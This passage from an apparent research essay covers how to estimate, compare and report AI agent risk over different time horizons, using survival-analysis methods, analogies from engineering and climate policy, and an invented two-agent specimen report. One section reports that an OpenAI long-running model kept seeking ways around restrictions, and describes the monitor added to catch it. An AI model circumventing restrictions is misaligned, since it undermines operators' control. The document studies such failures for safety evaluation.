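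Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, with good results. But this was an easy test of extrapolation, because they put 30% of 7,725 reworded queries in the test set and the rest in the deployment set, which was therefore little more than twice as large. Different wordings of the same request probably also appeared in both sets.

Other researchers are trying to estimate rare behaviour directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches for it by sampling a model's internal activations instead of texts, and treats forecasting as a complementary approach. Such methods are still needed even when tests simulate realistic use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is, but loses resolution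 once the behaviour is rare enough.

### From one agent to many

A company that tests one agent may later run thousands. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one harm, 1 − (1 − F)^N, holds only if the agents' outcomes are independent, but the agents may share a model's flaws, work on the same tasks or depend on the same outside services. The table compares three fleets of 1,000 agents. Each fleet has an average risk of 0.1% per agent, so its expected number of harms is one. In the second and third fleets, every agent may have the same flaw, and the agents are harmless without it.

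| Fleet | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms if any occur |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw that gives each agent a 1% risk | 10% | 10 |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw that gives each agent a 10% risk | 1% | 100 |

Assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one harm in the second and third fleets, but greatly understates the chance of many harms at once. The first row would badly mislead an insurer or regulator worried about 100 companies losing data in the same week.

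Shared flaws and services also change how much we can learn from testing copies in parallel. If a flaw is always active, testing many copies will find it quickly. But suppose agents cause harm only when a cloud service fails and they all start improvising. A 110-day test of 1,000 copies yields about 300 system-years of agent behaviour but only 110 days of the cloud service's behaviour. If no such failure occurs in that time, the upper bound on its rate is 3/110 per day, or about ten a year, however many copies were running.

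An evaluator also cannot treat a fleet as one agent with more attempts. Bouke points out that N agents with K attempts each have the same risk as one agent with N × K attempts only if the attempts are interchangeable, the hazards are identical, and the whole fleet stops as soon as any agent's run ends. With 1,000 attempts, the earlier agent with a 1% chance of harm and a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt has a 10% risk of harm. If ten such agents are independent and have 100 attempts each, the risk that at least one causes harm is 65%, because the others continue when one stops safely.

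If agents can communicate, one that finds a way around a restriction may tell the others, but one that recognises a task is impossible may persuade them to stop. Bouke therefore treats it as an open question whether sharing information works like a larger budget. To test this, an evaluator could give two fleets the same total number of attempts, provide only one with a shared message board, and compare how often harm occurs.

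### Changes that invalidate an estimate

A test estimate can apply to a longer deployment only if the system and its use stay similar enough, but developers often change the system. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent all year and updates the model every month. Each version accumulates about eight system-years. Even if no harm occurs, the upper bound on a version's yearly risk is 30%, and the company never observes a version beyond its first month. It can count earlier versions' exposure only if it has reason to think the new version is at least as safe.

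A small update can greatly change a model's rare behaviour, so good results on ordinary prompts don't show that this behaviour has stayed the same. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, using a game in which the model must keep a password secret. One version of the training was designed to change the model as little as possible. It hardly changed the first words of the model's replies to ordinary prompts, but it reduced the model's highest chance of revealing the password by a factor of about 400 on average. Without a safeguard against making the model riskier, training improved the forecasts but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

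Changes in what users ask can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one query, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording. In the password game, forecasts based only on the mildest type of attack had 4.5 times the squared error of those based on a representative mixture. Real attackers also adapt to what works, and Jones and colleagues didn't study this.

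Even a relative measure may not carry over to new conditions. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers' crash rates differ between the two cities. Waymo's rate is 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human rates are 2.49 and 6.71. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to the human rate in Los Angeles would give an estimate of about 0.25 crashes per million miles, less than a third of Waymo's actual rate there.

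Developers can reduce these problems by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use and updating the forecast as queries arrive. This would show whether the model was getting closer to giving a harmful answer before it gave one. This method would work better for gradual changes than for a new attack that succeeds on its first day.

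An estimate made under one step limit may also fail to carry over to another if the agent knows its limit, so Bouke recommends that evaluators state whether they disclosed it. Bouke argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. An evaluator could measure it by giving agents the same tasks and telling some that they have 20 steps, some that they have 200, and the rest nothing about the limit. If the hazards over the first 20 steps differed between the groups, a short test with a disclosed limit would be a poor guide to a long deployment.

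## Which horizon should an evaluation use?

A test predicts a deployment best when the two are equally long, but a test that long is often impossible, and it isn't always clear what counts as the length of a deployment. Evaluators could measure harms over one of an agent's runs, over the time between its owner's reviews, or over a period long enough to include harms that appear long after the agent acts. The choice can determine which system looks safer. For example, the ranking of agents A and B reversed on day 7.

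### Five candidate rules

The server agent described earlier has a 1% chance each day of making an unauthorised deletion. Suppose the company gives it a new job every morning, reviews its permissions every 90 days and expects to replace it after a year. A deleted file typically causes trouble after 14 days, and the company keeps backups for 30 days.

| Rule | Horizon | Chance of at least one deletion |
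|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical run | 1 day | 1.0% |
| Time the harm takes to appear | 14 days | 13% |
| Time within which it can be reversed | 30 days | 26% |
| Time until the next review | 90 days | 60% |
| Expected life of the deployment | 365 days | 97% |

The length of a typical run suits decisions about single jobs, but a single length can misstate the risk when run lengths vary. Suppose 90% of runs last 10 steps, 10% last 500, and every step carries a 0.1% chance of harm. A test of 10 steps gives a risk of 1%, but 4.8% of all runs cause harm, and about four fifths of those are long runs. Using the average length of 59 steps gives 5.7%, which is too high. An evaluator should therefore test short and long runs in the proportions in which they occur. The proportions should come from the work to be done, not from each agent's own record, because an agent that often crashes has short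 runs and would get a short test.

A company deciding whether to adopt a system should consider harms over the whole time it expects to use the system, since the decision leads to all of that use. But few companies know how long they will keep a system, and few evaluators can wait a year for an answer.

A manager who can withdraw the agent at each review only has to decide whether to run it until the next one. The time between reviews is therefore a natural horizon, and it is often short enough to test. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But risks that are acceptable over one period can add up over many. If a company approves any system with a risk below 6% for the next quarter, a system with a steady 5% quarterly risk passes every review but has a 46% chance of causing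 harm within three years. Keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require a quarterly limit of about 0.25%.

Review dates can also move. Anthropic (2026) says it lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. If a company's risk limit covers "the period until the next review", a change like this raises the measured risk of the same system from 5% to nearly 10%, so the company has to adjust the limit too.

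How long a harm takes to appear determines how long evaluators should watch for it, but not how long they should run the system. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest a period of 12 months for limits on AI risk because it fits the yearly business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. One remedy is to count an earlier event, such as the acquisition of the weapon, instead of waiting for deaths. When nobody knows the delay, as with the effects of chatbots on loneliness, evaluators cannot use it to set a definite period for watching.

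The time limit for reversing a harm matters mainly for deciding how often to check for it. With 30-day backups, a company that checks its files every week can restore every deletion. If it checks only every 90 days, it will find about two thirds of deletions too late. This rule doesn't help with harms that are irreversible from the start, such as a leaked password.

An evaluation should combine these rules. The period of use should run until someone can next change the decision, or until the work ends if that comes sooner. Follow-up should last long enough for the harm to appear, with checks often enough to catch it while it is still reversible. The risk over the expected life then shows whether a series of acceptable periods adds up to an unacceptable total. The server agent would fail on the period of use alone, since few companies would accept a 60% chance of an unauthorised deletion before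 the next review.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI saw these failures during limited, monitored internal use and paused access. When a restriction got in the way, earlier models would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

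OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen, on the principle that an evaluation should reflect the "distribution and horizon length" of runs in real deployment. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and as of 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

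This is good evidence that tests suited to earlier models can miss the failures of a more persistent one. It is weaker evidence about how much the length of the tests mattered. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, which suggests an effect of length. But OpenAI gives no failure rates by run length, and the old tests may have lacked the right obstacles rather than ended too early. Running the new tests with a short limit would help separate these explanations. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so its account doesn't establish which ones made the model safer.

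### Short windows against long ones

The most practical argument for short windows is cost. An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 days of running can do either 1,000 one-day runs or 11 runs of 90 days. The table shows what the evaluator would find with each design if an agent could cause two kinds of harm.

| Harm | 1,000 one-day runs | 11 ninety-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs in 5% of runs, always on the first day | About 50 cases | 57% chance of finding none |
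| Occurs in 20% of runs, always after the first week | No cases | 9% chance of finding none |

The short runs measure the early harm well but miss the late harm completely. The long runs will probably reveal the late harm, but 11 runs are too few to measure either harm.

Short runs have other advantages. They finish before the developer replaces the model, whereas adding computers cannot shorten a 90-day run. They leave less time for other causes to intervene, which makes it easier to attribute a harm to the system. An evaluator can also repeat the same short test on every new model and compare the results. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, writing that shorter periods are easier to assess but longer ones are more comprehensive.

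Akkil and colleagues, who ran the simulated towns, argue for long windows. They note that most agent evaluations last minutes or hours, whereas deployments may last weeks or months. Over that time an agent accumulates memories and reacts to other agents, and small biases in how it uses tools or takes risks can compound. OpenAI gives the simpler reason that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Delayed harms are another reason, at least for long follow-up.

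An early difference between AI systems can be visible without showing how it will develop. Akkil and colleagues' towns had visibly diverged within the first week of the 15 days, which gives some support to the argument that a short window is enough. The researchers also consider forecasting from early data a realistic goal. But extending the early trends would have overstated crime in the mixed town, where it levelled off, and put Grok's and Gemini's towns in the wrong order.

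Supporters of long windows have good answers to the objections about comparability and attribution. A one-day test of agents A and B may be easy to repeat, but it would mislead anyone planning to run them for a month every time. A comparison group helps with attribution, though it requires a larger sample. The objections about cost and speed are harder to answer. A reasonable compromise is to run many short tests before release and a few long ones that continue afterwards, and to limit access until the long tests are finished.

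### Failures per demand or per hour

Engineers faced a similar choice with safety equipment. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems, measures failure in different units depending on how a system is used. Lundteigen and Rausand explain why in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. An emergency shutdown system is idle most of the time, and if it breaks, nothing bad happens until someone needs it, so the important figure is the probability that it fails on demand. A railway signalling system works constantly, and its failure can lead directly to an accident, so the important figure is its hourly failure rate.

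The per-demand measure applies to systems that face no more than one demand a year. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* gives the limits for each of the standard's four safety levels.

| Safety level | Failures per demand, for rare use | Failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
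| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| 4 (highest) | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Lundteigen and Rausand ask why the dividing line is at one demand a year. One possible justification is that the two scales roughly agree there. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system that faces one demand a year and fails on one in 10,000 demands fails about once in 88 million hours, which is close to the hourly limit for the same level.

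The same distinction works for AI. A safeguard against requests for weapons instructions matters only when someone makes such a request, so failures per attempt are the natural measure. An agent with permanent write access to a database is more like the railway signal, and failures per hour suit it better. Lundteigen and Rausand convert the first measure into the second by multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the rate of demands. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts will fail about once a century if it faces ten attempts a year, but about ten times a year if it faces 10,000. Attacks, unlike emergencies in a factory, may become more frequent once attackers learn that they work.

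A safeguard that is rarely needed can also break without anyone noticing, so its reliability depends on how often someone tests it. If faults develop at a low, constant rate, testing twice as often halves the average probability that the safeguard is broken when needed. This is a reason to regularly test any monitor meant to shut down an agent in an emergency.

The standard's numerical limits are harder to apply to AI safeguards. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* explains that the per-demand figure concerns whether a system is available to perform its function, whereas software may be available and still perform it wrongly. The main worry with an AI safeguard is that it will perform its function wrongly.

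### Methane over 20 and 100 years

People in climate policy have long disagreed over whether to use short or long horizons. To compare greenhouse gases, governments convert each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap the same heat over a set period. According to EPA's *Understanding Global Warming Potentials*, a tonne of methane is equivalent to 81 to 83 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only 27 to 30 over 100. The figure falls over the longer period because methane traps much more heat but lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere, while some of the carbon dioxide stays for thousands of years. The figure for CF4, an industrial gas with a lifetime of 50,000 years, rises from 5,300 over 20 years to 7,380 over 100.

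The choice of horizon can reverse a decision. If a government can cut either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, cutting the methane prevents more warming over 20 years, but cutting the carbon dioxide prevents more over 100 years.

Abernethy and Jackson (2021), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons*, propose that the policy goal should determine the horizon. Using 213 scenarios in which global temperature peaks and then falls, they estimated that a peak of 1.5 °C would come in 2045 and a peak of 2 °C in 2079. Counted from 2021, the horizons are 24 years (90% interval 7 to 41) and 58 years (41 to 74). A tonne of methane is equivalent to about 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the shorter horizon and about 42 over the longer one, so the methane cut is better for the 1.5 °C goal and the carbon dioxide cut for the 2 °C goal.

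Their horizon shrinks each year as the target date approaches. The same is true of an AI system with a fixed replacement date. A company that needs a new agent only for the last three days before that date should choose A over B, even if B would have been better at the start.

Countries adopted the 100-year figure as a convention for the Paris Agreement. The UN's climate panel has written that the standard horizons "should not be considered as having any special significance". The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, defends the 100-year figure as designed for the long term and scientifically robust. EDF's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential* describes a proposal to report the 20-year and 100-year figures together, because either alone is incomplete. Abernethy and Jackson object that reporting both still leaves an arbitrary choice between them.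 This matters for anyone who has to make a single decision. For AI, a conventional horizon would still make published results comparable, and each company could add results for the horizon that fits its own plans.

### Periods in safety frameworks and laws

Older industries state their risk limits per unit of exposure. Aviation's target, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, the risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these limits with the capability thresholds that leading AI developers mostly use, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

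A capability threshold needs no horizon, because it concerns what a model can do, not how often harm follows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons. A developer whose model crosses this threshold should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This standard specifies no probability or time period. The policy also calls for safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", but it does not define how long circumvention must last to count as sustained.

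*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored another framework zero on whether it expresses its risk tolerance in numbers. That framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the severity or giving a probability. OpenAI may have an opportunity to do better, since it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

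Koessler and colleagues argue that any limit on risk needs a period, and that a shorter period requires a stricter limit because it covers less of the total risk. But they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. This is a fair reason to omit the period for catastrophic risks, where it adds little to a probability that nobody can estimate, but a poor one for harms that evaluators can count, such as unauthorised deletions.

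The best-known time periods in AI laws are deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. These deadlines don't limit how often incidents occur, so a developer that has one every week can still comply. The reports could still help to measure risk, because a regulator could count incidents over any horizon if it also knew how much people had used each system.

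The EU's AI Act comes closer to a rule about risk itself. Koessler and colleagues quote a provision that requires safety measures for the most powerful general-purpose models to reflect the severity and probability of the risks. The quoted provision doesn't specify the period over which that probability should be measured.

### Choosing the horizon after seeing the results

Without an agreed horizon, a developer can test a system and then publish the result for whichever horizon makes it look safest. The maker of agent B could advertise its 30-day risk and the maker of agent A its one-day risk, and both figures would be accurate. Climate policy has a similar problem. Abernethy and Jackson write that the choice between 20-year and 100-year horizons often depends on political perspectives or vested interests.

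Choosing among several horizons can produce an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose two agents are equally safe, and a developer compares their harms at five horizons, spaced so that similar numbers of harms fall between them. If the developer applies the usual 5% significance test each time, the chance that at least one comparison shows a significant difference is about 14%. With ten horizons, it is about 19%. A reader who sees only the significant comparison can't tell that the developer tested other horizons.

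A developer can get a similar advantage by ending a test after a long stretch without harm but continuing after a bad start, which will tend to make its published rates too low. It can also choose between harm per hour and harm per task, as in the example of the two invoice agents. Bouke's conditions for a valid estimate rule out both practices because they require the evaluator to fix the horizon and the attempt unit in advance. Many evaluations don't give readers enough information to check this. In Bouke's audit, 53 of the 102 evaluations counted only whole runs, episodes or tasks, or gave no budget in the unit they used for attempts.

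The remedy is for the developer to publish a plan before the first run. The plan should specify everything a complete risk statement needs, including the harm and the horizon. It should also give the length of follow-up, the rule for ending the test and a reason for the horizon, such as the date of the next review. The developer can report other horizons later if it labels them as additions. If the plan includes a 30-day figure and the developer doesn't report it, readers will know it is missing.

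Koessler and colleagues make a related argument for setting the acceptable level of risk before estimating the actual risk, since this prevents motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. But they warn that a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest remedies such as having regulators verify the estimates and requiring companies to involve outside assessors.

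Planning the horizon in advance offers less protection if the developer already knows what the test will show. The maker of agent A may know from an earlier version that the agent's risk is steady, and commit in advance to a one-day test. Developers should therefore base the horizon on how customers will use the system, or let someone with no stake in the result choose it. A plan can also be wrong, since evaluators can't foresee every failure, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. Developers should treat the planned horizon as the minimum they must report, and add longer tests when failures appear in use that the plan didn't cover.

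## How should risk be reported for deployments of different lengths?

One customer may use an agent for a week and another for a year, and the developer can't run a separate test for every customer. The developer can instead publish a curve of risk against length of use, so that each customer can look up the risk for the length of time they plan to use the agent. Most published evaluations don't contain enough information to draw this curve.

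### What evaluations record now

In the audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations mentioned earlier, Bouke checked whether each one recorded what a risk curve requires.

| What the evaluation provides | Yes | In part |
|---|---|---|
| Separates runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed | 10 | 10 |
| Says whether the agent knows its budget | 10 | 0 |
| Records safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 | 11 |
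| Separates blocked attempts from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
| Releases step-by-step records | 20 | 6 |

The first gap is the most damaging because in 79 evaluations, a reader can't tell which runs failed and which ran out of budget, so nobody can work out how many runs were still under observation at each step. Ninety evaluations, including most of those 79, don't report whether the agent is told its budget, so it's unclear whether the results would hold under a different one. The evaluations also count attempts in 17 different units. None of the 102 provides everything needed to estimate the hazard of each kind of ending. The closest is a study of reasoning effort that released 840 runs and recorded blocked and successful attempts, but not safe stopping.

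The audit has limits. One person did the first reading of every evaluation, and read 67 in full, 29 in part or through a secondary source, and six only as abstracts. Later passes rechecked 50, so the other 52 depend on a single reading. For some questions, Bouke recorded "no" when an evaluation didn't mention a distinction, although its developers may have made it without saying so. Resolving every partial or unclear answer in the evaluations' favour would raise the count for safe stopping from 26 to 38, still well under half.

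Bouke proposes a minimum reporting standard based on these gaps. An evaluation should

- state its attempt unit, its budget and whether the agent knows the budget
- record safe stopping separately from failure, and report how often it happens
- report the share of runs that exhausted their budget
- record attempts to do something out of bounds separately from their effects
- release step-by-step records, or at least the number of each kind of event at each step.

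The last item takes little effort to provide and lets anyone calculate the curves. Under the standard, incident reports should state whether the agent could have completed the task within its authority, whether it had a way to stop and used it, and what allowed the harm to happen. They should also state how many agents were involved, how they shared information, and when the incident occurred, was discovered and became public.

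Official guidance has only begun to cover how to report risk for deployments of different lengths. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that does not cover agents, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. NIST, the US standards institute, has a draft guide that covers agents and has a section on reporting, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The research paper *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that future benchmarks vary the time horizon and report how performance declines as it grows.

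### Curves and the runs behind them

The main part of a sound report is a cumulative incidence curve for each way a run can end, drawn with the Aalen-Johansen estimator. At every horizon, these curves and the share of runs still going add up to 100%. The curves show whether an agent with little recorded harm completed its work or, like agent X, discussed earlier, mostly crashed.

The report should include a table below the curves giving the number of runs still under observation at regular points, with running totals of harms, other endings and cut-offs. These numbers matter most at the right-hand end of the curves. If 500 runs start but only six reach step 200, one harm at that step cuts the estimated survival curve by a sixth. In *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research*, Morris, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) worry that readers put too much weight on differences in this part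 of the curve, where chance is most likely to explain them. In their survey of 1,274 people, mostly statisticians and clinicians, 83% found a plot with a fuller table like this more useful than the standard plot.

Of 50 trials that Morris and colleagues reviewed from four leading medical journals in 2013, 47 gave the number of patients under observation, but only five showed confidence intervals. *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Cro and colleagues, 2022) reports that a consensus group of trial specialists recommends including both in plots of harm. For harms that can recur, the group recommends plotting the mean cumulative count instead.

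A pointwise 95% confidence band has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one horizon, but a lower chance of containing the whole true curve. A simultaneous 95% band is wider, so that it has a 95% chance of containing the whole curve. A customer who chose a horizon in advance can use the pointwise band, but anyone scanning the curve for a convenient horizon needs the simultaneous one. *Gone with the Record* (2022) advises stating next to the plot the range the band covers, the unit of time and how censored cases were treated.

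Standard formulas for these intervals can fail when harm is rare. Fay, Mateja and Grieco (2026), in *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint*, describe a vaccine study in which all 20 catfish in one vaccinated group survived a parasite and all 20 unvaccinated fish died. The standard method puts the difference in survival at exactly 100 percentage points, with no uncertainty. Likewise, an evaluator who saw no harm in 20 runs of an AI system would get an interval of 0% to 0%, whereas an exact method gives 0% to 17%. Fay and colleagues recommend an alternative that had at least its nominal coverage in every case they studied, though its intervals can be wider than necessary.

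The report should also list the risk at several horizons that the evaluator fixed in advance, because reading values off a plot is imprecise. If any horizon is longer than the test, the evaluator should say so. *Individual patient data network meta-analysis*, a study of cancer treatments, used a main horizon of ten years and a secondary one of five, and stated that only the ten-year figures needed extrapolation.

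### Mean time without harm

Mean time without harm condenses the curve into one number. It is the area under the survival curve up to a horizon K,

M(K) = integral of S(t) from 0 to K,

and Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, proposed it as an alternative to the hazard ratio in medical trials. When exposure comes in whole days, the area is S(0) + S(1) + … + S(K−1). This is the average number of days until harm or the horizon, whichever comes first, counting the day of the harm itself.

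The table applies it to agents A and B from earlier, where A has a steady 1% daily hazard and B has a 5% hazard on its first day and 0.2% a day after that.

| Horizon | Cumulative risk, A | Cumulative risk, B | Mean days without harm, A | Mean days without harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 5.85% | 5.95% | 5.85 | 5.73 |
| 7 days | 6.8% | 6.1% | 6.79 | 6.67 |
| 12 days | 11.4% | 7.1% | 11.36 | 11.35 |
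| 13 days | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.25 | 12.28 |
| 30 days | 26% | 10% | 26.0 | 27.8 |

(A's two figures match only because its daily hazard is 1%.)

B has the lower cumulative risk from day 7, but its mean time without harm is longer only from day 13. B loses many harm-free days to first-day harms and takes almost another week to make them up. The two measures therefore rank the agents differently from day 7 to day 12.

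The right measure depends on whether delaying the harm is worth anything. If an agent does useful work every day until it deletes something and the company withdraws it, a later deletion is better, and the mean reflects that. If the harm is a leaked password, most companies will care much more about whether it happens than about when. Fay and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where the mean can miss the advantage of a treatment with worse early survival but better survival at six months.

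Two agents with very different risks can have the same mean time without harm. For example, if one agent causes harm on day 1 in 10% of deployments and another causes harm on day 20 in 29% of deployments, both average 27.1 days without harm over a 30-day horizon.

An agent can also get a better mean by not working. With a 50-step limit, agent X, which crashes often, averages 45.9 steps without harm, compared with 40.9 for agent Y. But X runs for an average of 4.5 of those steps, and Y for 32. A report should also give the mean running time.

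A mean is hard to interpret without the exact horizon. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports that agents in the 20-step marshmallow game waited 16.47 steps on average. But 82.4% of agents never took the marshmallow, and if each of them counted as waiting 20 steps, they alone would bring the average to 16.48, which is above the reported figure. The steps are numbered from 0 to 19, so the longest possible wait was probably counted as 19.

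Every summary leaves something out, which is why none of them can replace the curve.

| Summary | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence at one horizon | When harm occurs, and how often it recurs |
| Mean time without harm | How many deployments end in harm, and whether the agent was still running |
| Average harms per hour | Whether the hazard rises or falls |
| Mean cumulative count | Whether a few deployments cause most of the harm |

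### Comparing two systems over a range of horizons

A developer should call one system safer than another over a range of horizons only if its cumulative incidence of harm is lower throughout that range. The developer should choose the range before seeing the results and include it in the claim, as in "safer for deployments of 1 to 30 days". If the cumulative incidence curves cross, the developer should report where they cross and how uncertain that point is.

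Such a claim should rest on a confidence band for the difference between the systems. Phillips and colleagues warn that bands around each group's own curve don't measure the uncertainty of the comparison, and they recommend a separate plot of the ratio between the survival curves. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) explains that if an evaluator has only the two separate bands, each needs a confidence level of about 97.5% for both to hold together 95% of the time. The difference is clear where two such bands don't overlap, but a direct comparison may still detect a real difference where they do.

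Crossing points are usually much less certain than the curves. If an evaluator estimates B's 5% first-day hazard from 10 harms in 200 deployments, the 95% interval is 2.4% to 9.0%. Even if every other hazard were known exactly, B's cumulative risk could fall below A's as early as day 3 or as late as day 12.

Estimates of the crossing point are least reliable when the curves cross at a shallow angle. McAndrew, Redfors and colleagues (2018), in *Crossing points in survival analysis sensitively depend on system conditions*, studied two Weibull curves that both reach 10% after one year but reach 18% and 20% after two. A 10% error in one of the curves' parameters could move the crossing point by as much as 100%. An estimated crossing on day 9 is therefore not a sound basis for choosing between two agents for a ten-day job.

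The same caution applies to the horizon at which the mean times without harm are equal, which is between days 12 and 13 for A and B. Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen (2020), in *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values*, show how to plot the difference in means at every horizon with a simultaneous band. They also resample the data to estimate the point where the difference returns to zero. Some resamples may have no such point, so the confidence interval can have no upper end. If more than 5% of resamples have no such point, they conclude that there is no evidence the means ever become equal.

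### Checks on cut-offs and scales

A comparison between systems can also be wrong because of how their runs ended. The report should say how many of each system's runs were cut off and why, and show whether those runs had more warning signs than the others. The SAVVY project found that competing events tended to be less frequent among patients on the experimental drug than in the comparison group. Treating those events as censoring would therefore have made censoring differ between the groups, which can bias the comparison. The same bias can arise when agents crash at different rates.

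Worst-case bounds are often too wide to settle a comparison. It is more informative to calculate how dangerous the cut-off runs would have to be to reverse the result. Suppose one agent causes harm in 10 of 100 complete runs. Another causes harm in 5 of 100, but a test server crash cuts 20 of its runs short before any harm occurs. The two agents would be tied if 5 of those 20 runs would have caused harm. That is a risk of 25%, about four times the 6% among its other 80 runs. Readers can judge whether the cause of the cut-offs makes such a difference plausible.

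The evaluator should then redraw the curves on at least one other scale of exposure, such as running time or completed tasks. For the two invoice agents, this check would have shown that the ranking depended on the scale. When the scales lead to different conclusions, the report should give both results and explain which scale matches the planned use.

### A specimen report

The example below compares two invented agents, C and D, that look after company servers.

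| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | First unauthorised deletion that takes effect |
| Unit and sample | One deployment; 500 for each agent, assigned at random |
| Time zero | The moment the agent gets write access |
| Exposure | Days since time zero |
| Horizons fixed in advance | 1, 7, 14 and 30 days, with an extrapolation to 90 |
| Planned observation | 30 days for 300 deployments, 14 days for 100 and 7 days for 100 |
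| Time allowed for discovery | 60 days after each deployment's observation ends |
| Agent told how long the test lasts | No |
| Updates during the test | None |

Some deployments have shorter observation periods because they started later, not because of how the agents behaved. The next table accounts for every deployment.

| By the end of | Agent | Harm | Work finished | Safe stop | Cut off | Still under observation |
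|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | C | 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 485 |
| | D | 15 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 465 |
| Day 7 | C | 17 | 60 | 13 | 82 | 328 |
| | D | 20 | 57 | 23 | 80 | 320 |
| Day 14 | C | 29 | 92 | 17 | 152 | 210 |
| | D | 24 | 93 | 31 | 148 | 204 |
| Day 30 | C | 50 | 137 | 23 | 152 | 138 |
| | D | 30 | 138 | 40 | 148 | 144 |

The risks below are Aalen-Johansen estimates from these counts. The brackets after each agent's risk contain a 95% interval for that horizon alone. The intervals for the difference are wider, so that we can be about 95% confident that all four contain the true difference at their horizons.

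| Horizon | Risk of harm, C | Risk of harm, D | D minus C, in percentage points | Mean days without harm, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.4% (0.05 to 1.4) | 3.0% (1.7 to 4.9) | +2.6 (+0.5 to +5.2) | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| 7 days | 3.4% (2.0 to 5.4) | 4.0% (2.5 to 6.1) | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 6.9 and 6.8 |
| 14 days | 6.4% (4.5 to 9.1) | 5.0% (3.4 to 7.4) | −1.4 (−5.5 to +2.6) | 13.6 and 13.5 |
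| 30 days | 13.4% (10.3 to 17.4) | 7.0% (4.9 to 10.0) | −6.4 (−12.3 to −0.9) | 28.0 and 28.5 |
| DATA END HERE | EXTRAPOLATION BELOW | EXTRAPOLATION BELOW | | |
| 90 days | 24% (19 to 31 if the harm hazard halves or doubles) | 10% (9 to 14 if the harm hazard halves or doubles) | −14 | Not estimated |

C is safer for one-day deployments and D is safer for 30-day deployments. At 7 and 14 days, the test doesn't show which is safer. The estimated curves cross on about day 10, but if the true curves cross only once, the intervals show only that they do so between day 1 and day 30.

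The 30-day result doesn't depend on how long the agents kept working, because C ran for 21.2 days on average and D for 20.9. It also holds on two other scales. C caused 0.63 harms per 100 days of running and D caused 0.34. For every 100 deployments that finished their work within 30 days, C had about 38 that ended in harm, compared with 20 for D.

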